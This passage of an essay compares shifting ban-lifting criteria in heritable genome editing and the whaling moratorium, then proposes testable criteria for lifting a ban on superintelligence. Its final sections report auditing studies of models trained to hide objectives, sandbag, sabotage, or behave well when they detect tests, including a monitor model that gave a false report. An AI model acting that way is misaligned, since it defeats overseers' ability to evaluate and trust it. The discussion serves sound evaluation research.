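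Baylis replied below Chapman's essay that societies had reached such agreements before, citing the ban on reproductive cloning and the rule against growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The cloning ban is weak support, because it is much easier to agree to forbid something hardly anyone wants than to agree to allow something many people fear. The 14-day rule is stronger support, since it permits research that a large minority considers wrong. It suggests that a consensus can last despite principled opposition, provided that consensus doesn't require everyone's approval.

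But Baylis had admitted in 2017 that she could not fully say how anyone would recognise a consensus. She mentioned Quaker meetings, where members can accept a decision without fully agreeing with it, and a Navajo practice of talking until opponents no longer think their view is worth pressing. Both work in communities whose members can meet, but it is hard to see how several billion people would follow either, and Baylis had not yet proposed a substitute.

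### He Jiankui and the criteria

In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, news broke that the Chinese researcher He Jiankui had edited embryos that became twin girls. He Jiankui had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. He told the summit that he had followed the committee's 2017 criteria.

He Jiankui had been citing the report for more than a year. MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* describes an ethics document from March 2017 in which he assured hospital reviewers that the American academies had just approved embryo editing for serious disease "for the first time". He did not mention the committee's view that nobody was ready to try it.

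Richard Hynes, the committee's other co-chair, said of He Jiankui, "He broke all the rules," which is only a slight exaggeration. There are much simpler ways to avoid HIV, a working CCR5 gene does not cause a disease, and the experiment was largely secret although the committee had demanded maximum transparency. He Jiankui also obtained the parents' consent himself, which research ethics forbids because people may feel unable to refuse the scientist in charge. Still, phrases such as "reasonable alternatives" left him room to argue his case, and Lovell-Badge wanted the next set of guidelines to give practical details rather than principles.

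Keeping the consensus condition might not have helped. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) quoted He Jiankui as saying that surveys and ethics statements had signalled majority support, so he could have claimed an undefined societal consensus too. Precise rules didn't stop him either. According to the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences' *Gene-edited babies* (2018), China already prohibited editing embryos for reproduction, and he violated four sets of regulations and guidelines. *The untold story of the circle of trust* (2019) reports that, by his publicist's count, about sixty people outside the study knew or suspected what he was doing, including some who had written the 2017 report. Some of them criticised him sharply in private.

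Many critics accused He Jiankui of defying an international consensus. Writing in Issues in Science and Technology, Baylis noticed that they meant at least three different things:

- **The law.** In a 2014 survey of 39 countries, 25 banned heritable editing by statute and four by guidelines, and the United States banned it in effect by blocking any review.
- **The opinion of scientists.** This was less united than it sounded, because Britain had legalised a treatment in 2015 that replaces a mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA, which is also a heritable change.
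- **The societal consensus in the 2015 statement.** David Baltimore, the biologist who chaired both summits, cited this one.

The 2015 organisers had written that the third consensus didn't exist yet, so nobody could have broken it. He Jiankui ignored their demand for one, but the American committee had dropped that demand the year before.

### From consensus to a pathway

The Hong Kong organisers didn't mention consensus in their first response, the National Academies' *Statement from the Organizing Committee on Reported Human Embryo Genome Editing* (2018). They cited the 2017 criteria and a British report, and wrote that it remained "to be determined" whether the experiment had conformed to them. Two days later they called the experiment irresponsible, along with any other clinical use at that time.

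The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) also proposes a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials. Its criteria include a compelling medical need and "attention to societal effects", but not societal consensus. Its summary of the 2015 statement notes that the earlier organisers thought clinical use irresponsible "at that time", but leaves out both of their conditions for changing that judgement.

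Five of the twelve people who signed in 2015, including Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, signed this statement too, so the defence that different people wrote the texts is much weaker for 2018 than for 2017. George Daley, another of the five, described the earlier conditions in his talk as "targeted goals", including "an approach towards societal consensus". Unlike a condition, a goal can remain unmet while trials go ahead.

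A few weeks later, the presidents of the two American academies and the Chinese academy called in *Science* for "broad scientific consensus". In The Hastings Center's *Scientists Disagree About the Ethics and Governance of Human Germline Editing*, Baylis and Darnovsky accused them of reserving the decision for scientists who already agreed with them. The presidents did want society involved, but as Baylis reads their editorial, they wanted agreement on the criteria for going ahead rather than on whether to go ahead.

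In March 2019 a group of other scientists and ethicists tried to restore the condition. They called for a moratorium, which Medical Xpress (2019) describes as a five-year pause, and proposed requiring "broad societal consensus" only within the country that wanted to proceed. That requirement is still vague, but a single country can use its parliament or a referendum to judge whether consensus exists.

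The academies and the Royal Society instead set up an international commission to write more detailed criteria. In its September 2020 report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the commission said that no one should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had clearly established that they could edit embryos precisely and reliably without unwanted changes. It would limit the first uses to serious single-gene diseases and to couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child by other means, a much tighter limit than "no reasonable alternatives". It asked for extensive societal dialogue before a country decided whether to allow such uses, but it did not ask for agreement.

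The organisers of a third summit, held in London in 2023, said heritable editing was still "unacceptable at this time". They added that public discussion was important for resolving "whether this technology should be used", so the question Baylis thought the academies had closed was open again.

In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, Baltimore and Lovell-Badge have since defended the whole series of statements. They write that such statements are "not meant to be set in stone", and quote the 2015 organisers' advice to revisit the subject regularly. The organisers had promised to revisit clinical use as science and opinion changed, but had not said they would revisit the conditions. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge also write that the 2015 conditions have still not been met, which would be odd if later statements had replaced them.

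### A ten-year pause

In May 2025 three organisations that represent researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing. They cited the lack of evidence on safety, the small number of uses, and "the absence of global ethical consensus" (International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy [ISCT], 2025). They also asked governments to strengthen legal bans and restrict access to the necessary equipment (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). These groups know the alternatives to heritable editing well, but many of their members also make them.

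A date is far easier to check than a consensus, but it is arbitrary, since ten years could pass without any agreement, or scientists could solve the safety problems in six. A date can also move. The Alliance's original decade would have ended in 2035, but in August 2026 its head, Tim Hunt, co-wrote *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026), which argued against heritable editing "for at least the next 10 years", or until at least 2036.

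In June 2026, *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026), in The Irish Times, reported work on human embryos with a newer editing technique that may make engineering them possible. The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that reversible edits would undermine the case for prohibition, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). Reversibility would address one concern from 2015, that genetic changes would be hard to remove from the population. Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want scientific and ethical standards backed by credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

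South Africa has gone back to consultation on heritable editing. Its health research ethics council withdrew the section on the practice from its 2024 guidelines after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates raised concerns, and a national dialogue in October 2026 reached no decision. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) adds that no country has a law explicitly permitting heritable editing.

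The same account describes a safety problem that could make a badly worded criterion impossible to meet. Testing a few cells can't confirm that an edit reached all of them, and testing every cell destroys the embryo, so no one could satisfy a rule that required confirming the edit in every cell of each implanted embryo. Researchers could satisfy a rule about error rates by editing many embryos under the same conditions and testing every cell in a random sample of them, although this would destroy the sampled embryos.

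### Rigging or revision

Of the four signs of strategic use, timing is the least damaging to the 2017 committee. No trial was waiting for approval, and the committee agreed with the 2015 organisers that it was too early for one, so replacing the consensus condition didn't rescue a project that had failed it. But the committee replaced the condition before anyone had seriously tried to find out whether a consensus was possible.

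The direction of the changes looks worse, because each one gave the public less power to stop a trial. Between 2015 and 2018, "consensus" became "input" and then "attention to societal effects". But the limits on what editing could be used for became tighter over the same period, and someone who only wanted to get editing approved would probably not have ruled out enhancement, which is potentially the largest market.

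There is some evidence that vague terms were held to different standards. The committee accepted that "serious disease" was vague and left societies to interpret it, while Charo rejected "consensus" partly because nobody had said what it meant. The committee could point to an existing FDA definition of a serious disease but had no similar starting point for consensus. It could still have tried to define consensus, as it did for much of the safety condition.

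It is hard to know whether either side would have kept its position if it had expected the opposite result. The committee knew of "significant public discomfort" with heritable editing, so it had reason to expect that a consensus test would fail. The Center for Genetics and Society's *CRISPR Regulation* expresses confidence that a "meaningful deliberative process" would reject heritable editing, and the group might have been less attached to deliberation if it had expected approval. Baylis makes a better case for herself, because she describes consensus as possible but always fragile and is willing to spend a long time looking for it.

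On balance, the record points more to an undeclared revision than to rigging. The committee had a respectable reason to drop a condition that might never be met, and that reason would have held even if the public had been enthusiastic about editing. But it should have said that it was dropping the condition and why. The 2018 organisers have less excuse, since several of them had written the original condition.

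A written definition would have forced people to address whether consensus existed. Suppose the 2015 organisers had defined broad societal consensus as a two-thirds vote by a country's legislature to permit a named use after a public consultation. Such a vote was plausible, since Britain's Parliament had voted to permit mitochondrial treatment that same year. The committee could then have reported that no country had met the condition, or argued that two-thirds was too high. To call consensus impossible, Charo would have had to explain why a legislature couldn't vote, and He Jiankui could not have cited opinion surveys as evidence of it.

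Baylis might well have rejected this definition, because a legislature can pass a law without the long and inclusive discussion she wants, and one country's vote would affect a gene pool that everyone shares. The organisers would have had to settle that disagreement in 2015, or admit that they couldn't. Even then, a later committee could have deleted the definition, because the statement had no legal force and nobody was responsible for enforcing it.

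## Commercial whaling: a ban kept after its scientific work was done

The academies dropped a condition for heritable genome editing that society might never have met. Whaling governments accuse the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, of adding one. They say its members banned commercial whaling until scientists could show how to do it safely, then asked for something else once they had the science. The record supports only part of that accusation.

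### What governments agreed in 1982

In 1972 a UN conference proposed a moratorium on all whaling. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) rejected the idea as unscientific and adopted a new system of catch limits instead (Øien, Biuw and colleagues, 2024, *Previous, current and future monitoring and management of common minke whales*). The system depended on comparing the size of each stock (the whales of one species in one area) with the size that would give the largest sustainable catch. The data for many stocks were too poor for this, so the IWC misclassified some of them and whaling continued.

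Meanwhile, governments opposed to whaling joined. The Commission had 14 members in 1972, and 37 took part in the 1982 vote on a moratorium. They approved it by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions. Changing the catch rules takes three-quarters of the votes cast for and against, so the moratorium passed with one vote to spare.

Paragraph 10(e) of the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* sets commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". Governments would keep these limits under review, "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, they would carry out a comprehensive assessment of their effects on whale stocks and consider changing them.

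None of this obliged anyone to lift the ban. A government that considered a change and voted against it would have kept its promise. The paragraph doesn't specify how many whales would be enough, and the word "thereafter" made a catch limit of zero the default, so the ban stayed in force when the deadline passed with the assessment unfinished. Once the ban was in place, the voting rule also let a minority keep it there. If all 89 of today's members voted, 23 could block a change.

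Still, whaling governments had some reason to expect catch limits above zero for certain stocks. According to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, the wording implied that better knowledge might make such limits possible. The same history attributes the 1982 decision to both scientific uncertainty and "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling", but paragraph 10(e) includes only the scientific reason.

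The treaty may explain the omission. As Donovan and Hammond point out in *Scientific Committee Handbook*, it requires changes to the catch rules to be "based on scientific findings". A government that thought killing whales was wrong in itself therefore had a legal reason to talk about uncertainty.

### How the new procedure set a limit

The IWC's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method of calculating safe catches of baleen whales such as blue, fin and minke whales. *Assessing the Precautionary Nature of Fishery Management Strategies*, by Kirkwood and Smith, describes how the committee built and tested the procedure. Kirkwood had chaired the committee from 1986 to 1988.

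The Commission agreed on three objectives: stable catch limits, the highest catch whalers could sustain, and an acceptably low risk of a stock falling below 54% of its carrying capacity, which is roughly its size before whaling. The limit on risk took priority over the other two.

The calculation needs only the record of past catches and survey estimates of whale numbers, with their margins of error. A simple population model then shows which combinations of three unknowns fit the data: how productive the stock is, how far whaling has depleted it, and whether the surveys count too many or too few whales. The procedure treats the surveys as much less precise than they appear, multiplying their standard errors by four, so one unusually high count cannot raise the catch limit very much.

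For each combination, the procedure calculates a catch limit. If the stock is at or below 54% of its original size, the limit is zero. Above that, it is

3 × *μ* × (*D* − 0.54) × *P*,

where *P* is the number of whales, *D* is that number as a share of the original stock, and *μ* measures productivity. With a *μ* of 0.02, a stock of 10,000 whales at 74% of its original size would get a limit of 120 a year. At 55% the limit would be 6.

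Because the data fit many combinations, this gives a range of possible limits, some more probable than others. The procedure picks one a little below the middle. Poorer data widen the range and so lower the chosen limit.

A catch limit for a whole ocean could still let a fleet wipe out one local stock. As Hammond and Donovan (2024) explain in *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission*, the procedure deals with this by dividing the sea into "Small Areas" with separate limits. Scientists draw more areas when they know less about where one stock ends and another begins.

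### A hundred years of simulated whaling

Nobody could responsibly test the procedure on real whales, so the committee's scientists simulated whale populations, gave them a history of catches, and generated surveys with realistic errors. Candidate procedures then set catch limits for 100 simulated years, and the scientists ran each scenario at least 100 times. The procedures used only the surveys and catch records, but the scientists knew the true number of simulated whales, so they could tell when a limit was too high.

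The assumptions behind the procedures were roughly correct in the easy trials, but the scientists deliberately made them wrong in the harder ones. In some of these, surveys consistently counted too many whales, or the bias changed over time. In others, catch records were inaccurate, epidemics struck, the environment deteriorated, or the whales bred differently from those in the model. The scientists also combined the problems that had done the most damage individually.

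They recorded the lowest population in each century and the lowest level at which a procedure still allowed whaling. They also measured how much whaling delayed a depleted stock's recovery. A procedure might mistakenly permit a catch below 54%, but a tiny catch would delay recovery only slightly.

By 1991 the committee had five candidate procedures that all performed satisfactorily, and it judged Justin Cooke's the best. Kirkwood and Smith report that most candidates did fairly well in the easy trials and that results differed much more in the hard ones. If the committee had tested only the expected conditions, it would have learned little about which procedure to trust.

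The simulations ran for 100 years, which is short for animals that breed so slowly, and some populations were still changing at the end. In later trials with sudden mass die-offs, a few simulated stocks came close to extinction no matter how cautiously the scientists set the procedure.

The committee also let governments choose the level at which a stock should end up after 100 years of whaling. It tested 60%, 66% and 72% of the original size and found all three scientifically acceptable. The Commission chose 72%, which allowed the smallest catches. This was an honest way to be strict, because governments that wanted more whales in the sea set a numerical target that whalers could still meet.

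### Hammond's resignation

In 1992 the Commission accepted a draft of the procedure and listed further steps required before anyone could use it. At its meeting in Kyoto in May 1993, it declined to adopt the finished version. The British scientist Philip Hammond resigned as chair of the Scientific Committee but stayed on as a member. In The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, he said the reasons for the refusal "were nothing to do with science, they were political". He complained in his resignation letter that governments had treated the committee's unanimous recommendations "with contempt".

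The committee doesn't settle scientific questions by voting, so scientists from whaling and anti-whaling countries had argued until they agreed. Hammond objected that governments had asked a scientific question and wouldn't accept the answer. He emphasised that adopting the procedure would not commit the Commission to lifting the moratorium, and that governments would still have to debate humane killing and international observers.

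*Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader's letter in The Independent, asked whether he expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the Commission. The question missed his point, since accepting a calculation as sound would not have given whalers control of anything. The letter also said that nobody outside the committee had yet established the simulation results, which was a fair reason to want an independent check.

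The US National Marine Fisheries Service reviewed the procedure, and by 1994 the Scientific Committee agreed that its own answers to the concerns from that review were adequate. Governments accepted in the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) that the procedure completed the "main scientific component" of a system for managing whaling. They also confirmed that nobody could use the procedure until the rest of the system, the Revised Management Scheme, was in the treaty's rules, and that nothing they had agreed authorised whaling contrary to the moratorium.

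### Inspectors and the Soviet catches

The most important missing part was a scheme of inspection and observation. The 1994 resolution gives a good reason for one. The Commission had learned that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including "substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales".

False records affect the procedure because past catches are one of its two inputs. However, the committee had already tested the procedure with inaccurate catch histories, and governments now asked for new simulations for each species and area, as well as an investigation of the old records. Future cheating was the more serious problem, because even a correctly calculated limit of 120 whales doesn't protect a stock if the fleet kills 500 and reports 120.

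The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (2000) traces the main elements of the inspection scheme to 1992. Whaling governments therefore can't say that opponents invented it after accepting the science in 1994, and opponents can't say that the Soviet revelations prompted it, although the revelations made it much easier to defend.

In June 1995 the British government told Parliament that there had been little progress (Hansard, 1995). By 2001 governments were still arguing about how many observers to require, how to track ships, how quickly crews should report a kill, and who should pay. They also discussed a register of DNA from every whale killed, which would let inspectors check whether meat on sale came from a legal catch.

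In 2004 the Commission's chair, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a complete package. It included observers or inspectors on all boats where practical, DNA registers, a compliance committee, and a rule against unnecessary suffering. It would have limited countries to whaling in their own waters for an initial period, perhaps five years. Paragraph 10(e) would have lapsed on a set date, but most catch limits would have stayed at zero because the Scientific Committee then had advice ready for very few stocks.

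Some governments thought this was a good basis for further work. Others objected that the checks on catches, welfare rules and compliance measures were too weak, and criticised its treatment of "scientific whaling", which the treaty lets governments authorise for research. Some also opposed any link between adopting the scheme and lifting the moratorium.

Japan proposed its own version in 2005, which would have ended the ban. It got 23 votes for and 29 against, with 5 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so it needed 39 of 52 votes to pass. In 2006 the working group declared an impasse and recommended no further collective work. Kenny, in *WORLD*, reports that Japan and its allies then narrowly passed a declaration in which they called the moratorium "no longer necessary" and complained of 14 years of failed negotiation. The declaration did not lift the ban, because changing the rules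 required a larger majority.

The leaders of the International Whaling Commission (2010) proposed a last large compromise, a ten-year interim arrangement. Governments did not adopt it, and negotiators had particular trouble agreeing on catch limits and international trade.

### Evidence and principle

The Commission never wrote a condition that would end the ban. Its texts list things that had to happen before governments would consider catches, but none of the texts specifies what would be enough. The International Whaling Commission (1999) still described the inspection system as one of these requirements five years after accepting the procedure. Whaling governments therefore overstate their case when they say that they met the condition and their opponents replaced it, although they had largely answered the scientific objection by 1994 for stocks with good surveys.

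Opponents made several different demands after 1991, and they deserve different verdicts.

| Demand | On record by | What could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| An outside check on the simulations | 1993 | A review, which the committee had answered by 1994 |
| Inspectors and observers | 1992 | An agreed scheme |
| DNA registers and market checks | 2001 | An agreed scheme |
| Humane killing | 1993 | Better methods, unless a government thinks no method is humane |
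| No link between the finished scheme and the end of the ban | 2004 | Nothing whalers could do |

The demands for outside review and inspection were reasonable. The Soviet Union had falsified its catch records, and DNA registers are a sensible way to catch anyone who does so again. Negotiators could still use the details to stall, and the published history doesn't show how many did. Some new evidence also favoured caution. In 2000 the Scientific Committee stopped treating its 1980s counts of Antarctic minke whales as current, after newer data suggested that there might be appreciably fewer. But the procedure could have dealt with that by lowering the catch limit, so it was a poor reason not to use the procedure at all.

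The demand for humane killing is harder to judge. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* says that Britain opposes all whaling except limited subsistence hunting by aboriginal communities, and argues that there is no humane way to kill a whale at sea. British negotiators nevertheless proposed welfare rules for the scheme. They may have wanted some protection for whales in case they lost the argument over the ban, which would be reasonable. But no data on killing times could have persuaded a government with that view to vote for whaling, so if it made humane killing a condition for its vote, the condition could never be met.

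Refusing to link the scheme to the moratorium is the clearest sign that a government objected on principle. A government could reasonably want a final vote once the scheme was finished, but if it would vote no regardless of how good the scheme was, its decision did not depend on observers, registers or simulations. The Independent reported in 1993 that the anti-whaling majority aimed to extend the moratorium indefinitely, however healthy the stocks became.

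Someone can accept every number in the procedure and still think it cruel to harpoon a whale for meat. Britain said roughly this in public. Paragraph 10(e) concealed the objection by directing everyone to the science, when many of the governments behind it may have had no scientific result in mind that would change their vote. On this reading, the problem was less that opponents raised the standard after 1994 than that they avoided admitting in 1982 that some of them had no scientific standard for lifting the ban.

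People can also build the ethical objection into the definition of a scientific word. *Norway raises its 2026 whaling quota*, by the British campaign group ORCA, argues that "sustainable" covers welfare and ethics as well as population modelling. If regulators accepted that definition, no count of whales could show that whaling was sustainable. ORCA could make the same case more plainly by calling whaling sustainable but wrong, at least where stocks are healthy.

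### Whaling outside the ban

The countries that still hunt whales commercially have adopted the procedure that the Commission won't use. Norway had formally objected to the moratorium, so the ban did not bind it, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. It sets its own limits with a variant of the procedure, but aims for 60% of the original stock instead of 72%. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters that July. Japan and Iceland also use the 60% target. The Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Fin whale Balaenoptera physalus*, which contains the scientific advice for Iceland's 2026 season, defends the figure by citing the IWC committee's simulations.

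The Commission therefore cannot decide whether these countries use the stricter setting, and its unfinished inspection scheme does not apply to them. Opponents of whaling can reply that the hunt is much smaller than it was. Norway took nearly 4,500 minke whales a year in the mid-1950s and has taken between 400 and 600 in most recent years. Øien and colleagues say the catch is now too small for the surveys the procedure requires to be economically viable, and that few experts can run its simulation tests. They want a cheaper method that is just as safe.

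The moratorium survived another challenge in October 2026, at the Commission's meeting in Hobart, Tasmania. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have made a return to commercial whaling possible, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026). St Lucia was among the co-sponsors. Both countries had voted for the moratorium in 1982. Grenada, which had not sponsored the resolution, withdrew it on the last day.

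Iceland's government plans to introduce a bill in February 2027 that would permanently ban commercial whaling, according to *Iceland towards ban on whaling* (Williams, 2026). If the bill passes, Norway and Japan would be the only countries that still allow it.

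## Writing criteria that can be both passed and failed

The whaling scientists had numerical targets and a tested procedure, but the governments never wrote down what result would end the ban. A criterion for lifting a ban on superintelligence needs tests on which safe and unsafe systems would perform differently, and a rule for what happens after each result.

Drafters could write criteria that can be both passed and failed by following five steps. First, they would fix the claim being tested and the numerical limits, including the acceptable level of risk. Second, they would have each side name the results that would change its verdict. Third, they would try the tests on systems whose flaws they already know. Fourth, they would require a safety case. Fifth, they would decide who may change any of this later. The order matters because anyone who sets the risk limit after seeing the test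 results can choose a limit that gives the verdict they want.

### Fixing the claim and the numbers

The Future of Life Institute's signatories want agreement that superintelligence "will be done safely". A statute could replace this with the claim that a particular system has a less than one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within 20 years if its developer builds and runs it under the terms of a licence. The statute would also have to define "catastrophe", which should probably include a permanent loss of human control even if nobody dies.

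A safety claim should cover a single system because one laboratory's success is weak evidence about its rivals. But separate risks add up, so legislators could limit the total risk instead. If ten systems equally shared a limit of one in 1,000, each would have to stay below one in 10,000.

The limit also has to be one that the available evidence can show a system meets. Suppose an unsafe superintelligence always causes a catastrophe and a safe one never does. A limit of one in 1,000 then requires 99.9% confidence that the system is safe. Suppose also that 80% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones pass a test. If a system starts with an even chance of being safe, one pass raises that chance to 94%, a second independent pass to 99.6%, and a third to 99.98%. Drafters who set this limit but allowed only one such test would unintentionally make it impossible to meet.

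Those figures assume an even chance of safety at the start. Someone who starts with a 1% chance needs five passes to exceed 99.9%. If the statute doesn't set the starting probability, a minister can decide the verdict by appointing an optimist or a pessimist to run the regulator. Legislators have no scientific way to choose this probability, but they can choose it in public before any company applies.

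Finally, the drafters have to specify which experts count, what share of them must agree, and how to treat "don't know" answers. In the invented group of 1,000 experts, the choice of whom to count alone could move agreement between 20% and 80%.

### Results that would change each side's verdict

Even a precise test settles little if the losing side can explain the result away. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he had predicted, she would find a reason within minutes why it fitted her view after all, an ability he called the "15 IQ point benefit". He did the same when she designed a test of his theory.

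Kahneman didn't think either of them was cheating. Before an experiment, people find it hard to see how a theory could survive an unwelcome result, so they concede that it couldn't. Afterwards they can work backwards from the result to a slightly altered theory, which is much easier. People can therefore act in good faith and still break a promise to accept a test, so asking them to promise more sincerely won't help.

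Daniel Kahneman developed a procedure for joint research between opponents, which he called adversarial collaboration. In the version he published with a critic, Ralph Hertwig, both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another experiment after seeing the results. A mediator they both trust records their predictions. The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania also asks opponents to agree beforehand that a test could change their minds.

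A large test of two theories of consciousness followed a similar plan. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) used predictions, pass and fail criteria and interpretations of each outcome that had been registered in advance with the agreement of both theories' supporters. Neutral teams then measured brain activity in 256 people looking at pictures. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, which the researchers mostly didn't find. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchronisation within the back of the brain, which they didn't find either.

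Both theories therefore failed a central prediction, but neither side conceded. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the researchers declined to give a verdict, and supporters of the first theory published their own reading of the data. Scientists can leave a question like this open for decades, but a regulator has to decide the application, so the statute should attach a consequence to the agreed result even if nobody changes their mind.

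The procedure is still worth having. Kahneman thinks researchers unconsciously choose experiments that are likely to support their views, and that opponents correct for this by pushing for experiments that could embarrass them. An AI company is probably bad at imagining how its own system could deceive it, so people who expect deception should design some of the tests, provided they also describe a result that would satisfy them.

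A mediator could check whether those descriptions are consistent, because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each result seems to them. Suppose an opponent gives a system a 50% chance of being safe and a 50% chance of failing a test, and says that a failure would lower the chance of safety to 10%. A pass must then raise it to 90%. If the opponent says that a pass would change nothing, at least one of their figures is wrong.

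An opponent who thinks the system has only a 5% chance of failing the test can consistently say that a pass would mean little, since it would raise the estimate only to about 52%. But this opponent is saying the test is too easy, and should propose a harder one.

### Trying the tests on known systems

The next step is to check the tests on AI systems that the organisers have made or chosen themselves. Some have deliberate flaws, which the tests should detect. Others are systems that both sides accept as safe, perhaps a chess program or a small, well-studied language model, and these should pass. If the chess program fails, no useful system could meet the criterion.

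In 2025, a group led by Samuel Marks tested auditing methods by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective and avoid revealing it, then asking four teams to work out what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. A criterion for lifting the ban should therefore give auditors the right to see the training data.

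That game had no innocent model, so it couldn't be used to measure how often the auditors would raise a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three innocent models. A team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners had to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities. In 160 person-hours, they caught one of the two guilty models, missed the other, and accused all three innocent ones. With further methods and another 80 person-hours, they classified two of the five correctly.

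In the first round, no safe model passed and half of the unsafe ones did. The audit's discrimination was −0.5, so a regulator would have done better by reversing every verdict. Five models are too few to estimate this figure reliably, and Taylor and colleagues offer no statistical guarantees. But a regulator who had used the same methods without testing them first would not have known there was a problem.

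A trial at Anthropic went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to review the results. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two.

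On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded damning behaviour by the other two, but its averages and summaries of thousands of conversations hid this. The researcher found the behaviour by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. A statute that accepted an average score as evidence would have let two saboteurs through.

These saboteurs also didn't try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues say that subtle underperformance would be much harder to catch, and that models might behave well whenever they detected an audit. One of the supposedly innocent models was also an imperfect example of a safe system. It gave a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor, though it hadn't learned this from the sabotage training.

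AuditBench is the largest of these efforts. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. On the models hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22.2%.

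All 56 models in AuditBench were trained to have a behaviour for the investigator to find, and an investigator that must always make ten guesses would report ten behaviours in a model that had none. AuditBench is therefore useful for comparing tools, but not for finding out how often a safe system would pass. People could also rig a trial of this kind by choosing which models to include. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, but helped little or not at all on the models that were hardest to audit. A developer could choose known systems that make an audit look excellent, and an opponent could choose ones that make the same audit look useless, so each side should supply some of them.

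### How many known systems are enough

Treutlein and colleagues' auditor caught all three saboteurs, but an auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would do the same one time in 20. The result is therefore weak evidence of a high detection rate.

Suppose the drafters want 95% confidence that unsafe systems pass a test less than 5% of the time and safe systems more than 80% of the time. If the auditors make no mistakes, they need 59 unsafe systems and 14 safe ones, because 0.95⁵⁹ and 0.8¹⁴ are both just under 0.05.

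Demanding a perfect record would be a mistake. A test that catches 99% of flawed systems and passes 95% of safe ones is much better than the drafters require, but it has only a 27% chance of judging all 73 systems correctly. If the test is tried on more systems, the drafters can allow some errors and keep the same confidence.

| Flawed systems | Safe systems | Mistakes allowed of each kind | Chance that the better test qualifies |
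|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 14 | 0 | 27% |
| 181 | 44 | 4 | 90% |

This works only if the systems differ from one another. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, so an auditor who can't recognise one behaviour may well miss all four models that have it.

### How far the results carry

Researchers can try a safety test only on weaker models with known flaws, because trying it on a superintelligence would require building one. Success on weaker models doesn't show that the test would work on a superintelligence, but failure is a good reason to reject it. If auditors can't find secrets that their colleagues planted in today's models, they shouldn't be trusted to find those of a smarter system.

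The planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, recognisable part of a model, while a flaw that emerged during ordinary training might be more spread out. They don't know which of their models best resemble future systems, and they recommend testing auditing tools on many different kinds.

Another difficulty is that audits don't look much like real work. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how easily test conversations could be told apart from real ones. Tests for cheating on coding tasks averaged 4.6% on their measure of realism, rising to 32.8% when they gave the automated auditor real instructions, tools and code. If 50% means the two are indistinguishable, a model would still have plenty of clues that it was being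 tested.

A regulator could learn from the trend in detection rates. If licensed laboratories build slightly more capable systems in stages, auditors can repeat the trial at each stage with new flaws. If they catch 99% of flawed systems at one stage, 97% at the next and 90% at the one after, the regulator would have a strong reason to stop before the tests fail completely. If detection stays high, the case for the next step gets stronger, although a system might still suddenly become able to fool the auditors.

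### A safety case and what would defeat it

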